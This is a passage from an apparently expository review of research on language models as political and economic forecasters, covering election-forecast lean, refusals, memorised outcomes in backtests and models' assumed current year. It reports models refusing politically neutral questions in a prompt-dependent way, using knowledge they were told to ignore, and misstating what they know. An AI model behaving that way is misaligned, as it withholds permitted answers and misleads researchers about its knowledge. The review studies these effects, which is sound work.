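GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave no usable answer about Harris. Parikh and colleagues warn that this may distort the results, because the remaining models could be the ones most willing to give confident numbers. But the missing answers can have only a limited effect on the average. If the other nine models averaged 60% and the polls 48%, the three missing models would have had to average 12% to bring all twelve into line with the polls. Refusals therefore can't explain the general overestimate, though one or more of the missing models might not have shared it.

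Refusals can distort results more when they depend on the prompt. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote on real Swiss referenda. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when given a short summary in German, but only 13% of the time when given the full official text. In German, Grok refused 22% to 27% of the time with the longer texts and less than 9% with the summary. A study that used only summaries would leave out Gemini and keep Grok, so its conclusions about "AI models" would depend on the choice of prompt.

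Refusals are also evidence about a model. Claude 3 Haiku's answers were unusable for Harris but not for Trump, although the two questions differed only in the name. The difference may come from post-training, since there is no reason to expect a base model to decline a question about one politician and answer it about another. But this is only one model, and its answers about Harris may not have been refusals, because Parikh and colleagues also excluded answers that they couldn't convert into percentages. Comparing refusal rates for many pairs of politicians would be a better test. It would show where post-training has made a model more likely to refuse, but not what number the model would otherwise have given.

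### Favouring a candidate and expecting one to win

A pollster can plan to vote for Trump, find that 47% of voters like Harris and expect her to win, all without contradiction. Nobody would infer the pollster's vote from the 47%, and a model's preference shouldn't be inferred from its predictions about voters either. Parikh and colleagues make the same point, noting that a model may simply reproduce skewed training text.

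In a paper dated the day before the election, Bradshaw and colleagues asked a model for each candidate's percentage of the vote in each state. They recorded the probability the model assigned to every whole number from 0 to 100, rather than drawing a single answer. The resulting forecast gave Harris 303 of the 538 electoral votes and a 95% chance of winning, but Trump won.

The 95% overstates the model's confidence because the calculation treats the states as independent. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance in each of seven states and needs to win four. The chance of success is 71% if the results are independent and 60% if the states all move together. Errors in election forecasts tend to run in the same direction across states, so the true figure is somewhere in between.

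The model's Democratic lean changed the predicted winner only in swing states, where the race was close. The lean may also have existed in other states, since a few extra points can't change the winner in California or Alabama. The model's "forecasts" for 2020 missed the actual vote shares by less than half a point on average. It could only have done that by recalling the results, so those forecasts aren't evidence of skill.

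A model's preference may still influence how it expects people to vote. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, and models may have learned to do the same. If so, the models that most favour Harris should also overestimate her popularity the most. Testing this requires measuring both the preference and the overestimate in the same models, which nobody seems to have done.

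The 2024 dataset contains a rough substitute, because Cen and colleagues also asked the models which candidate was the most trustworthy, competent, corrupt and so on. Averaged over the models, Harris and Trump scored about the same on "likable", "trustworthy" and "competent". Harris scored higher on "compassionate" and Trump on "corrupt". For every trait, the models declined to choose more than 40% of the time, and a question about who is the most likable can be read as a question about public opinion. These answers don't show a preference strong enough to explain a forecast of 80%, but they don't rule one out.

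### Left on a questionnaire, centrist in referenda

Barmettler's study shows that even the preference is hard to measure. He first gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered tightly to the left of the parliamentary average. He then had eight models vote yes or no on 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026, and compared their votes with six parties' recommendations.

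For each model, he correlated the parties' positions from left to right with how often the model agreed with them. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, and all eight models had a higher correlation on the referenda. Five of them agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right in referenda, but this is a weak test because there were only eight models and their questionnaire positions were similar.

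Barmettler attributes the change to the difference between abstract principles and concrete policies, but the questionnaire also asked about concrete policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The tests differed in other ways too, as the questionnaire had a four-point scale and came with arguments for and against, while the main referendum test required a yes or no and gave only a summary.

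He also suggests that models reject change when they have to vote on it, which would move them away from left-wing parties. This fits Grok, which voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral's model, which voted yes on 8. Both rejected conservative proposals about as often as progressive ones. The other six voted yes about half the time, so a tendency to reject change can't explain why they also moved away from left-wing parties.

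Memory is a more serious problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of the Swiss public in 47 of the 48 referenda, and its training data could have covered most of them. A model that copied the results from memory would agree with each party exactly as often as that party had been on the winning side. It would therefore tend to agree most with the centre parties, which usually win most often in Switzerland, although Barmettler argues that remembering the results would not make a model agree with the centre. He found no significant drop in agreement with the public on referenda held after a model's release, but the two models for which he gives figures had only eight such votes each.

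When GPT-5.4 votes, it may be stating a preference, predicting what the Swiss will do or remembering what they did. Researchers who want to infer a preference from a forecast have a similar problem, because the forecast may not reflect a preference. The models' questionnaire answers were close together, which also makes a shared left-wing lean a poor explanation for the differences in the 2024 models' estimates of Harris's popularity. The 2024 models may not have been as close together, since most of the Swiss sample is newer. If they were, their lean could explain why they overestimated her popularity, but not why some did so by 10 points and others by 40.

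### Simulated moderates in South Korea

Other researchers ask a model to play individual voters and then add up the votes. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) simulated 5,000 voters for each of six South Korean elections. Census and survey data determined their ages, regions, education and politics, and 48% were moderates. A model received one voter's description at a time and chose a candidate. In the first version, which used the Chinese model Qwen3-30B, 97% of the moderates voted for the progressive side.

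This doesn't mean the model predicted that 97% of real moderates would do so. If it gives each moderate a somewhat better than even chance of voting progressive, and always picks the likelier option, every simulated moderate will vote progressive. Kang's sampling setting has a weaker version of this effect. It squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, so a single choice with an 85% chance comes up 97% of the time. The calculation is only approximate because the model also wrote a short justification before voting, but it shows that a simulation can exaggerate how strongly a group leans one way.

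Kang then told the model that moderates have voted for both sides and are about equally likely to support either, and that it should judge as the voter, not as an AI. He compared this prompt with one that only told the model to act as a Korean voter, using Qwen3 and the Korean model EXAONE on five elections. With the added instructions, the progressive share among moderates fell from 82% to 59% on average, and the typical error in a candidate's vote share fell from 36.8 to 7.1 points.

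The progressive share varied widely around the averages, ranging from 28% to 95% even with the corrected prompt. With the bare prompt, it was between 70% and 100% in nine of the ten cases, but in the 2024 parliamentary election only 2% of Qwen3's moderates voted progressive. A fixed progressive preference would not produce this pattern, but putting nearly all moderates on whichever side seems slightly more likely would. The corrected prompt also largely supplies the answer, so the improvement shows that instructions can change the votes, not that they remove an underlying bias.

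The two models then erred in opposite directions on the presidential election of June 2025. Qwen3 gave the progressive Lee Jae-myung 61.3% of the vote, but he won 49.4%. EXAONE gave the conservative Kim Moon-soo 58.4%, but he won 41.2%. Part of each error arose because the simulations left out a candidate who won 8.3%. Among people who voted for Lee or Kim, Lee won 54.5%, so Qwen3 was about 7 points too favourable to him and EXAONE about 13 points too favourable to Kim. Both models simulated the same voters in the same election, so models do not all bring the same political lean to such simulations.

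The description of the race also mattered. In the 2017 Korean election, the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4% of the vote but only 0.9% in Qwen3's simulation. When Kang listed him first, described his promises in more detail and presented the election as a three-way race, his simulated share rose to 18.8%. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that simulations with some GPT models were about as accurate as late pre-election polls for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. As with the Korean election, the models' training data could have included the result, which makes such accuracy hard to interpret.

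### The 2026 midterm elections

Developers have since replaced all the models in the 2024 dataset, so its figures are weak evidence of how current models forecast politics. The US midterm elections of November 2026 offered a chance to repeat the study, but much less evidence is available. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which party would win each chamber of Congress. When he told them to consult polls, betting markets and his own forecasting model, all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both. Without those sources, six of the ten predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate.

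The unanimous forecast is poor evidence of a Democratic lean, because the sources already favoured the Democrats. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final odds from the prediction market Polymarket, which gave the Democrats a 94.5% chance in the House and 76% in the Senate. They won about 255 to 260 of the 435 House seats. A model with no political lean, given these odds, would also have predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers.

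The split over the Senate is more informative, since it shows that the chatbots did not all favour the Democrats when they had to rely on what they had learned in training. But this was an informal test in a partisan newsletter, with one forced choice per chatbot. A chatbot that gave the Democrats a 49% chance would count as predicting a Republican win, just like one that gave them 5%. Asking for probabilities would fix this. Researchers could also ask the same models, before an election, whom they would vote for and how popular they expect each candidate to be. That would be the missing test of whether preferences and forecasts go together.

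## Forecasts of events the model has already read about

A model that Bradshaw and colleagues tested could forecast the 2020 election almost perfectly because the results were in its training data. Most cases are harder to spot. Researchers often backtest models by asking them to forecast past events as if the outcomes were unknown. This saves months of waiting, but if the events happened before the training cutoff, the model may have memorized them. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) found signs that memorization accounted for about a third of one model's apparent ability to predict share prices from headlines. Their evidence that memorization was the cause is weaker than they suggest, but other studies leave little doubt that models have memorized a great deal of economic data.

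### How recall passes for foresight

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic figures, giving it only the name of the series and a date. For dates before its knowledge cutoff of October 2023, the model could reproduce unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point and, for some days, the exact level of the S&P 500. They found no such recall for later dates.

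A model that remembers an outcome can still write a sensible analysis that leads to it. The researcher wants to know what the model would have forecast if its training text had stopped on the day of the forecast, but can only observe a model that has read later text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the model's answers alone can't show what it would have forecast, because a correct answer could come from either skill or memory. Knowing about later events can also change a model's judgment even when it doesn't recall a specific figure. For example, a model might call a 2007 article about housing optimistic if its training text ended that year, and negative if it had read about the crash of 2008.

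Even a faint memory can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a contaminated forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a model's forecast is a weighted average of the actual outcome and the forecast it would make without remembering that outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and its weight is w. If the forecast without memory is 40% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. The formula doesn't account for misleading memories.

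The choice of questions can also give away an answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being backtested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the tester already has the answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one earlier set of questions, at least 3.8% could have been settled so soon only if the event happened early.

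### Asking with only a name and a date

Gao and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-32B to stop extrapolating, measure memory with a recall query. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a stated cutoff of December 2023. The query names a company and a date and asks whether the company's closing share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer from memory with "up", "down" or "unknown". Since the query contains no news or financial figures, any lean towards up or down must come from training. The researchers read off the probability the model gives each word and calculate

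Lookahead Propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means that the model commits itself to a direction, and a value near 0 means that it answers "unknown".

Kodak is their most striking case. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, the model gave a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If a researcher showed this model the loan headline and asked whether it was good news for the shares, a correct answer would be weak evidence about the model's judgment. Asking about the days on either side would show whether the model remembers that day or only that Kodak's shares rose sharply around then.

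Over 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, propensity averaged 0.41. It was close to 0 for about 42% of the headlines and at least 0.95 for about 23%.

The recalled direction can also be wrong when propensity is high. In the half of the sample with higher propensity, the expected return was only 0.31 percentage points higher when the model was certain of "up" than when it leaned neither way. The reported spread of returns suggests that a typical daily move was roughly 2%, so perfect recall would have produced a difference of about 2 points. By that rough calculation, the model's confident recollections were right about 58% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the analysis compares companies on the same day and so doesn't count correct recall of whether the whole market rose or fell.

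### Testing whether memory reaches the forecast

A model could remember an outcome without using it. To test for this, Gao and colleagues also showed the model each headline and asked whether it was good, neutral or bad news for the share price, scored as +1, 0 or −1. They then fitted the regression

next day's return = β₁ × signal + β₂ × propensity + β₃ × (signal × propensity)

with additional constants for each company and each day. The signal is the score for the headline. If β₃ is positive, headlines predict returns better where the model claims to remember the outcome, as they would if memory were leaking into the forecast.

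In a regression on the signal alone, each one-step increase was associated with a return 0.21 points higher. In the full regression, the increase was 0.14 points where propensity was 0 and 0.30 where it was 1. A rise of one standard deviation in propensity added 0.067 points to the signal's effect, or about 32% of the original 0.21. In a second test, the model used transcripts of companies' calls with investors to predict their capital spending two quarters later. The equivalent share in that test was 12%, and it was only just statistically significant.

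Turbulent markets could also produce a positive β₃. Propensity averaged about 0.88 in 2020, when prices moved unusually far in both directions. If good news lifts prices more in such a year, the signal will have a larger effect at high propensity even without memorization. The test's proof rules this out by assuming that the unpredictable part of returns varies equally at every level of propensity. Dividing each return by the share's recent volatility would be a simple check.

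Gao and colleagues rely instead on headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, where β₃ was no longer significant. But this sample was a twelfth of the size. On the same scale as before, one standard deviation of propensity adds an estimated 0.058 points, with a margin of error of about 0.11. That is close to the original 0.067, so the 2024 data can't show that the effect disappeared. They do show that the model can extract useful information from a headline without memory, since each step up in the signal went with a return 0.44 points higher, twice the earlier figure.

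The test could also miss heavy contamination. In the model of leakage behind it, a forecast equals the honest expectation plus a share c of the surprise, meaning the part of the return that nobody could have predicted. The slope of returns on forecasts is then

slope = (V + cS) / (V + c²S)

where V is the variance of the honest expectation and S the variance of the surprise. If S is 99 times V, the slope is 1 with no leakage and 5.5 when c is 0.1, but falls back to 1 when the forecast is a perfect copy of the outcome. β₃ can therefore be small or negative when leakage is strong. The headline test is less exposed to this problem because its signal has only three values.

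### Whether "unknown" means that the model doesn't know

For dates in 2024, average propensity fell to 0.000007, and it never exceeded 0.0001. Part of this drop probably comes from a learned habit of answering "unknown" about late dates, though Gao and colleagues treat the drop as proof that propensity measures memory.

When the model answers "unknown" for days in 2024, it seems to be responding to the year itself and not only to a lack of memory. In the half of the earlier sample with lower propensity, the recalled direction had no detectable relation to returns, so the model apparently remembered nothing useful about those days either. Yet propensity there averaged 0.041, more than 5,000 times the 2024 average. If a lack of memory were the only reason for answering "unknown", propensity should be similar for forgotten days before the cutoff and days after it. The model may have learned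 to respond to the year in post-training, or from training text in which 2024 was nearly always in the future.

The habit probably doesn't hide real memories of 2024. About 99% of the tiny probability left on "up" and "down" was on "up", compared with about 65% in the earlier sample. A model that remembered individual days but didn't give an answer should have put more of that probability on "down" for many of them. So the model's memory did run out, but the sudden fall in propensity is weak evidence of when. Asking about invented companies, whose share prices no model can remember, would measure the habit directly.

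Llama-3.3-70B seems to overstate how recent its knowledge of other financial facts is. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the model on dated facts about the American economy, share prices and interest rates. In one prompt, it had to choose the correct value from a short list. In another, it also had to label its answer as known or a guess. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021, but it continued to label its answers as known for facts dated up to early 2023.

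GPT-5, by contrast, understated its knowledge. It chose correctly for 76% of the facts in the main comparison, where guessing would score about 27%, but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. A statement such as "I don't know the outcome" is therefore poor evidence that a question is safe to use in a backtest.

A prompt can also change the apparent end of a model's knowledge. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when President Biden had met China's leader Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no record of a meeting. After they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official one, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The press had discussed a November visit in October, so the model may have guessed the day, but its first answer depended on the cutoff it assumed.

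### Why telling a model to forget doesn't work

The usual remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o not to use information from after 2010, then asked whether economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and its training cutoff. For quarters after the training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. That figure is rough because only a few such quarters had passed, but the drop is too large to be due to luck.

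Training stores what a model learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A prompt to answer as of a past date doesn't change the weights, so to obey it, the model would have to identify everything it learned from later text and keep it out of every step of its reasoning. Lower accuracy wouldn't prove that the model had obeyed, since it might remember the outcome and imitate a worse forecaster. Obedience can also be superficial. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of facts it said it already knew fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

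Removing names and dates from the material does not reliably stop a model from recognising well-known companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a call with investors after removing the names, places, dates and numbers. It identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also recognised every such call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leaks in models' explanations of their forecasts. They split each explanation into separate claims, measured how much each claim moved the forecast, and checked when it had become public. When the models were told to respect the date, claims that weren't yet public accounted for 5.2% of the influence on the forecast for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions from after the models' cutoffs,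 the figures were between 0.2% and 0.6%. These small shares cover only what the models wrote down, and a remembered outcome can move a forecast without appearing in the explanation.

Search can also leak later facts. When Zhang and colleagues let the models search with a date filter, later facts accounted for 16.7% to 18.5% of the weight even on questions from after the models' training cutoffs, so those facts must have come from the web pages. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize awarded that October. ForecastGym avoids this problem by using stored search results.

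### Moving the same forecast to 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, look for leaks without asking a model what it remembers. They give it three figures for the American economy (the central bank's interest rate, growth and inflation) and ask it to forecast one of them a year ahead. One prompt gives the real date of the figures, such as 15 May 2005. The other gives the same figures but sets today's date as 15 February 2030. Both include an instruction to use no other knowledge from after May 2002.

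A forecaster who obeyed the instruction to use only the permitted information would give the same range of forecasts for both dates, because that information is identical. The three-year gap is meant to make knowledge of conditions in 2002 nearly useless for either date. Eliseev and Seleznev drew 100 forecasts per prompt for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed this test for all three quantities, with the largest differences around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

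With the figures from November 2008, all three models gave lower forecasts under the real date. Kimi-K2 often mentioned interest rate cuts and stress in the financial system, which it had been told to ignore. DeepSeek-V3.1 did not always mention such events directly, but it concluded under the real date that the economy was in or entering a recession, and it emphasised inflation more under the fake date. With the figures from May 2021, all three models forecast higher growth under the real date because they identified the period as the recovery from the pandemic. Many of Kimi-K2's explanations openly cited the recovery, while Qwen3 mostly described it as something it was not allowed to consider.

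These examples involve two biases. Lookahead bias comes from training data about what happened after the forecast date. Context bias comes from details of the situation at that date that are in the training data but not in the prompt. An economist in May 2021 knew about the pandemic, so a model that draws on the same knowledge isn't using information from the future. But when the model forecasts events a year after its release, it will have much less information about the current situation, so its record for 2021 will overstate how accurate those forecasts are.

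A second version of the test moves the knowledge limit to the real forecast date, so the model may use the context of the time. If a model had passed the first test, failing the second would suggest context bias. All three models failed both, so the results can't separate the two biases. Even the first test doesn't isolate lookahead bias, because a model that fails it may be using only events from the three forbidden years before the forecast date. In the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read by hand, references to events after the forecast date were rare. One example is a Qwen3 forecast from the second test, dated August 2008, that cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

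The models might also react to the date 2030 itself, regardless of what they remember. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this by allowing knowledge up to August 2025 and moving the supposed date through the years to 2035. Forecasts mostly changed little, although Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, and with the figures from early 2025, changing the supposed date mattered about as much as switching from the real date to the fake one. The large differences around 2008 and 2020 are therefore more convincing evidence of memory than the small ones elsewhere. Similar forecasts under the real and fake dates would not have ruled out memory either, since it could affect both forecasts equally.

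### Where a model's knowledge ends

Testing only on events after the cutoff avoids the problem in principle, but developers' stated cutoffs are imprecise. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish these dates to warn users about outdated answers, and that a date may cover only the first stage of training, while later stages use more recent text. They suggest adding a buffer of a few months or using only events after the model's release.

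A model's knowledge also doesn't stop at a single date. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was already at chance two and a half years before its stated cutoff. Its memory varies by topic too. In tests by Gao and colleagues, its propensity averaged 0.41 for daily share prices but 0.03 for companies' capital spending. A cutoff measured on one kind of fact may therefore be wrong for another.

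A drop in accuracy doesn't reliably show where a model's cutoff is. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have read the answers. Four of the five did significantly better, relative to human forecasters, on the older questions. Models know more about the world as it was near the end of their training text, and that knowledge gradually becomes outdated. A backtest score therefore reflects a mix of skill, recent knowledge and leaked outcomes.

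A sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage, because knowledge should become outdated gradually. Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-5.5's Brier score jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that related models had made at the time. Relative to other developers' models, the jump was 0.034, which could be chance.

### Models that cannot have read the outcome

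Some researchers train models only on text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) includes a model whose training data, including the instruction-following examples, contains nothing written after 1999. That model can forecast more than two decades of real events without having read about any of them. *NoLBERT* (2025) uses only text from 1976 to 1995, with a start date as well as an end date because words change their meaning. For instance, "running a program" once meant organising an event.

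Such a model can serve as a control for estimating how much of another model's accuracy depends on later text. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used financial news to predict the next day's share returns. Trading on their date-limited model's output earned about as much for the risk taken as trading on the output of leading models, so they concluded that lookahead bias was modest. This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' estimate of a third, because the models differed and He and colleagues fitted a separate prediction model on top of the language model.

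These controls are weak because they are small. Qian and colleagues found that small date-limited models scored near chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they had retained little even from the period their training data covered. If such a model forecasts worse than GPT-5, it may be because it is less capable, so a fair comparison needs a control of similar ability. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in a Qwen model with a better-matched control, but their estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

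They also made a cleaner comparison by training two copies of a Qwen base model on the same ordinary text plus news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents gave the outcomes, and the other's omitted them but were otherwise the same. Training on a single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063. On questions without such documents, the copies did equally well. Like matched checkpoints, the two copies differ in one known respect, so the improvement must come from training on the outcomes.

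### What remembered outcomes reveal about training

Leakage makes a forecast evidence of what the model was trained on rather than of its skill. Recall is stronger for periods and companies that were more prominent in the news. Llama-3.3-70B's propensity for capital spending peaked in the crisis years of 2020 and 2008, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o remembered the share prices of prominent companies best.

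Recall queries could therefore help test explanations based on missing coverage, such as the one Cao and colleagues gave for GPT-4.1's optimism about Chinese companies. One could give GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 just a company's name and a month, and ask what happened. If only DeepSeek R1 recalled the events, that would support the explanation. It wouldn't prove that the news was missing from GPT-4.1's training text, because another prompt might still elicit it.

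A correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembered it either. A model could have answered 47% of Qian and colleagues' numerical questions correctly by picking the value closest to the previous month's. It could also have answered most of their interest rate questions correctly with "no change", because the central bank left rates unchanged in 78% of the months tested. The researchers excluded that 47% from their main measure of knowledge and gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight.

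Memory can also hide the dispositions that earlier sections tried to measure. In the Kodak case, an optimistic tilt of 0.5 in log-odds would raise the probability only from 0.9999 to 0.99994. A model could be strongly optimistic and show no sign of it on events it remembers. Tests for optimism therefore need events from after the cutoff, or material that doesn't let the model recognise the event.

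## Which year the model takes to be the present

A backtest can fail because the model was trained on text about what came later. A real forecast has the opposite problem, because the model's training text stopped months or years before anyone asked the question. Developers often put the current date in the prompt to make up for this. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that, with the date in the prompt, a small model can give the right year but still use verb tenses that fit an earlier one.

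### Two ways to measure the assumed present

The first measurement uses unfinished sentences such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there". The researchers add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" as the next word and compare the total with that for "is", "are" and "will". The associative year is the first year for which the past forms have the lower total. For example, if the past forms get 55% and the others 38% after "In 2022 there", but the past forms get 40% and the others 52% after "In 2023 there", the associative year is 2023. The same shift from the past tense to the present and future also appeared in other sentences, including some where the verb came before the year.

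The second measurement is the declarative year, which is the model's average answer to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models get similar prompts written as text to continue.

The associative year comes from the training text. People write "in 2022 there will be" before 2022 and "in 2022 there was" afterwards. If the text ends in 2023, past-tense sentences about the latest years have had little time to build up, so the year at which the more common verb switches from "was" to "will be" should fall near the end of the text. OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has public training data, which allowed a direct check. In samples of that data, counts of the phrase "In [year] there" with each verb put the switch at 2020 for the first stage of training on text and 2024 for the second. Between the stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023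 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

The declarative year becomes consistent across prompts only in post-training. Before it, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts. After training on example answers, it gave 2023 every time, which was also the most common year in the examples. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this training with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave one consistent year, 2021. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the declarative year shifted to within a year of the target in all eight versions. So learning to follow instructions makes the answers consistent, and the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

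### Estimating a training cutoff from a model's answers

Across 13 base models, the associative year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. An earlier method, from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), was off by 2.71 years. It computes perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, for documents from each month and takes the month with the lowest perplexity as the cutoff.

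That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which estimates a separate cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia. If developers trained a model on recent news but an old copy of Wikipedia, the method could correctly date the Wikipedia copy and still miss the overall cutoff by years. The 13 models are also an easy test. Five have cutoffs in 2020 and eight in 2023, so guessing 2023 every time would give an average error of only 1.15 years. The associative year does separate the two groups, since it was 2019 or 2020 for the models with 2020 cutoffs and 2021 to 2024 for those with 2023 cutoffs. It was earlier than the actual cutoff for eight models and later for one.

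*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for sudden drops in their scores. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, so a single cutoff date describes it poorly. Asking models for their cutoff dates was unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its score dropped, and xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, about a year before its drop.

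### Trying to move both years

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change the assumed present. For every year from 1900 to 2250, they put "The current year is" and that year in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They had trained one OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters with a dated system prompt. Its declarative year matched the target year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, and its associative year matched in 1.7%. Without that training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

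They also tried the altered training examples described above and direct edits to a few of the model's weights. The table gives the results for four of the eight targets they tested with every method. The declarative year comes first and the associative year second.

| Target | System prompt | Altered examples | Edit for declarative year | Edit for associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
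| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

None of the methods moved both years reliably. But the 1.7% figure may understate how well prompting works in practice, because most of the targets were decades or centuries away. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 targets. A forecaster usually needs to move the model only a year or two past its cutoff, and the prompt moved both years to 2029. It was still unreliable, since a target of 2041 produced an associative year of only 2024.

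Results for nine other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, varied widely. In Qwen3.5-27B, the prompt moved the declarative year to the target every time and the associative year 53% of the time. In Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 100% and 1%. Unusually, in Gemma3-4B the prompt moved the associative year to the target more often than the declarative year, 40% of the time compared with 23%.

### Evidence for separate mechanisms

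As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a set of numbers called activations. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the larger OLMo2 model on pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". At the last token of the year, they replaced one component of the first prompt's activations with the same component from the second. If this component encodes whether a year is past or future, the sentence about 1960 should now continue in the present or future tense. They found a component that worked this way in layers 4 to 22. Swapping a random component gave the predicted tense only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where both years required the same tense.

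They then switched off small parts of the network to see which ones mattered for each task. For verb tense, the parts that process the year mattered most. For stating the current year, the parts that process the first word of the prompt often mattered most, even when that word had nothing to do with time. The other important parts differed between prompts such as "What is the current year?" and "Current year:".

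Some of this difference comes from the tasks. The question "What is the current year?" doesn't contain a year, so the model can't answer it by processing one. The weight edits are better evidence of separate mechanisms, because an edit that moved one of the two years by decades left the other within about three years of 2023. Making both edits in the same model would show whether they can work together.

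A model may also have more than two notions of the present. When asked about the most recent Olympics, Nobel prizes and elections, the OLMo2 base models gave an outdated answer 81% of the time and the current one 4% of the time. Their verb tenses had implied a present close to the cutoff, but their knowledge of recent events was years behind.

### Old facts under a new date

Much larger models also give outdated facts after being told the date. Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 in July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province various places belong to. At least 20 models usually gave the new province when the question mentioned the reform, so they had learned about it. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers.

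Adding the current date to the system prompt helped little when the models answered without reasoning first. Ten of the twelve models tested this way still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. Starting the question with "as of" and the month and year worked better, and when the models also reasoned first, seven out of eight never gave only the old province. When the date was in the system prompt instead, GPT-6 still gave only the old province at least 70% of the time, even with reasoning.

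The models may take an earlier year to be the present, but the old addresses in the questions could also have led them to give old answers. When the questions used the new place names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly gave the new province first.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found a similar preference in four base models, so it can arise before post-training. They looked at cases where a question included a date and the model could name the newer holder of a position, such as head of state. Without the date, the model gave the previous holder a higher probability than the newer one in 4% to 10% of these cases.

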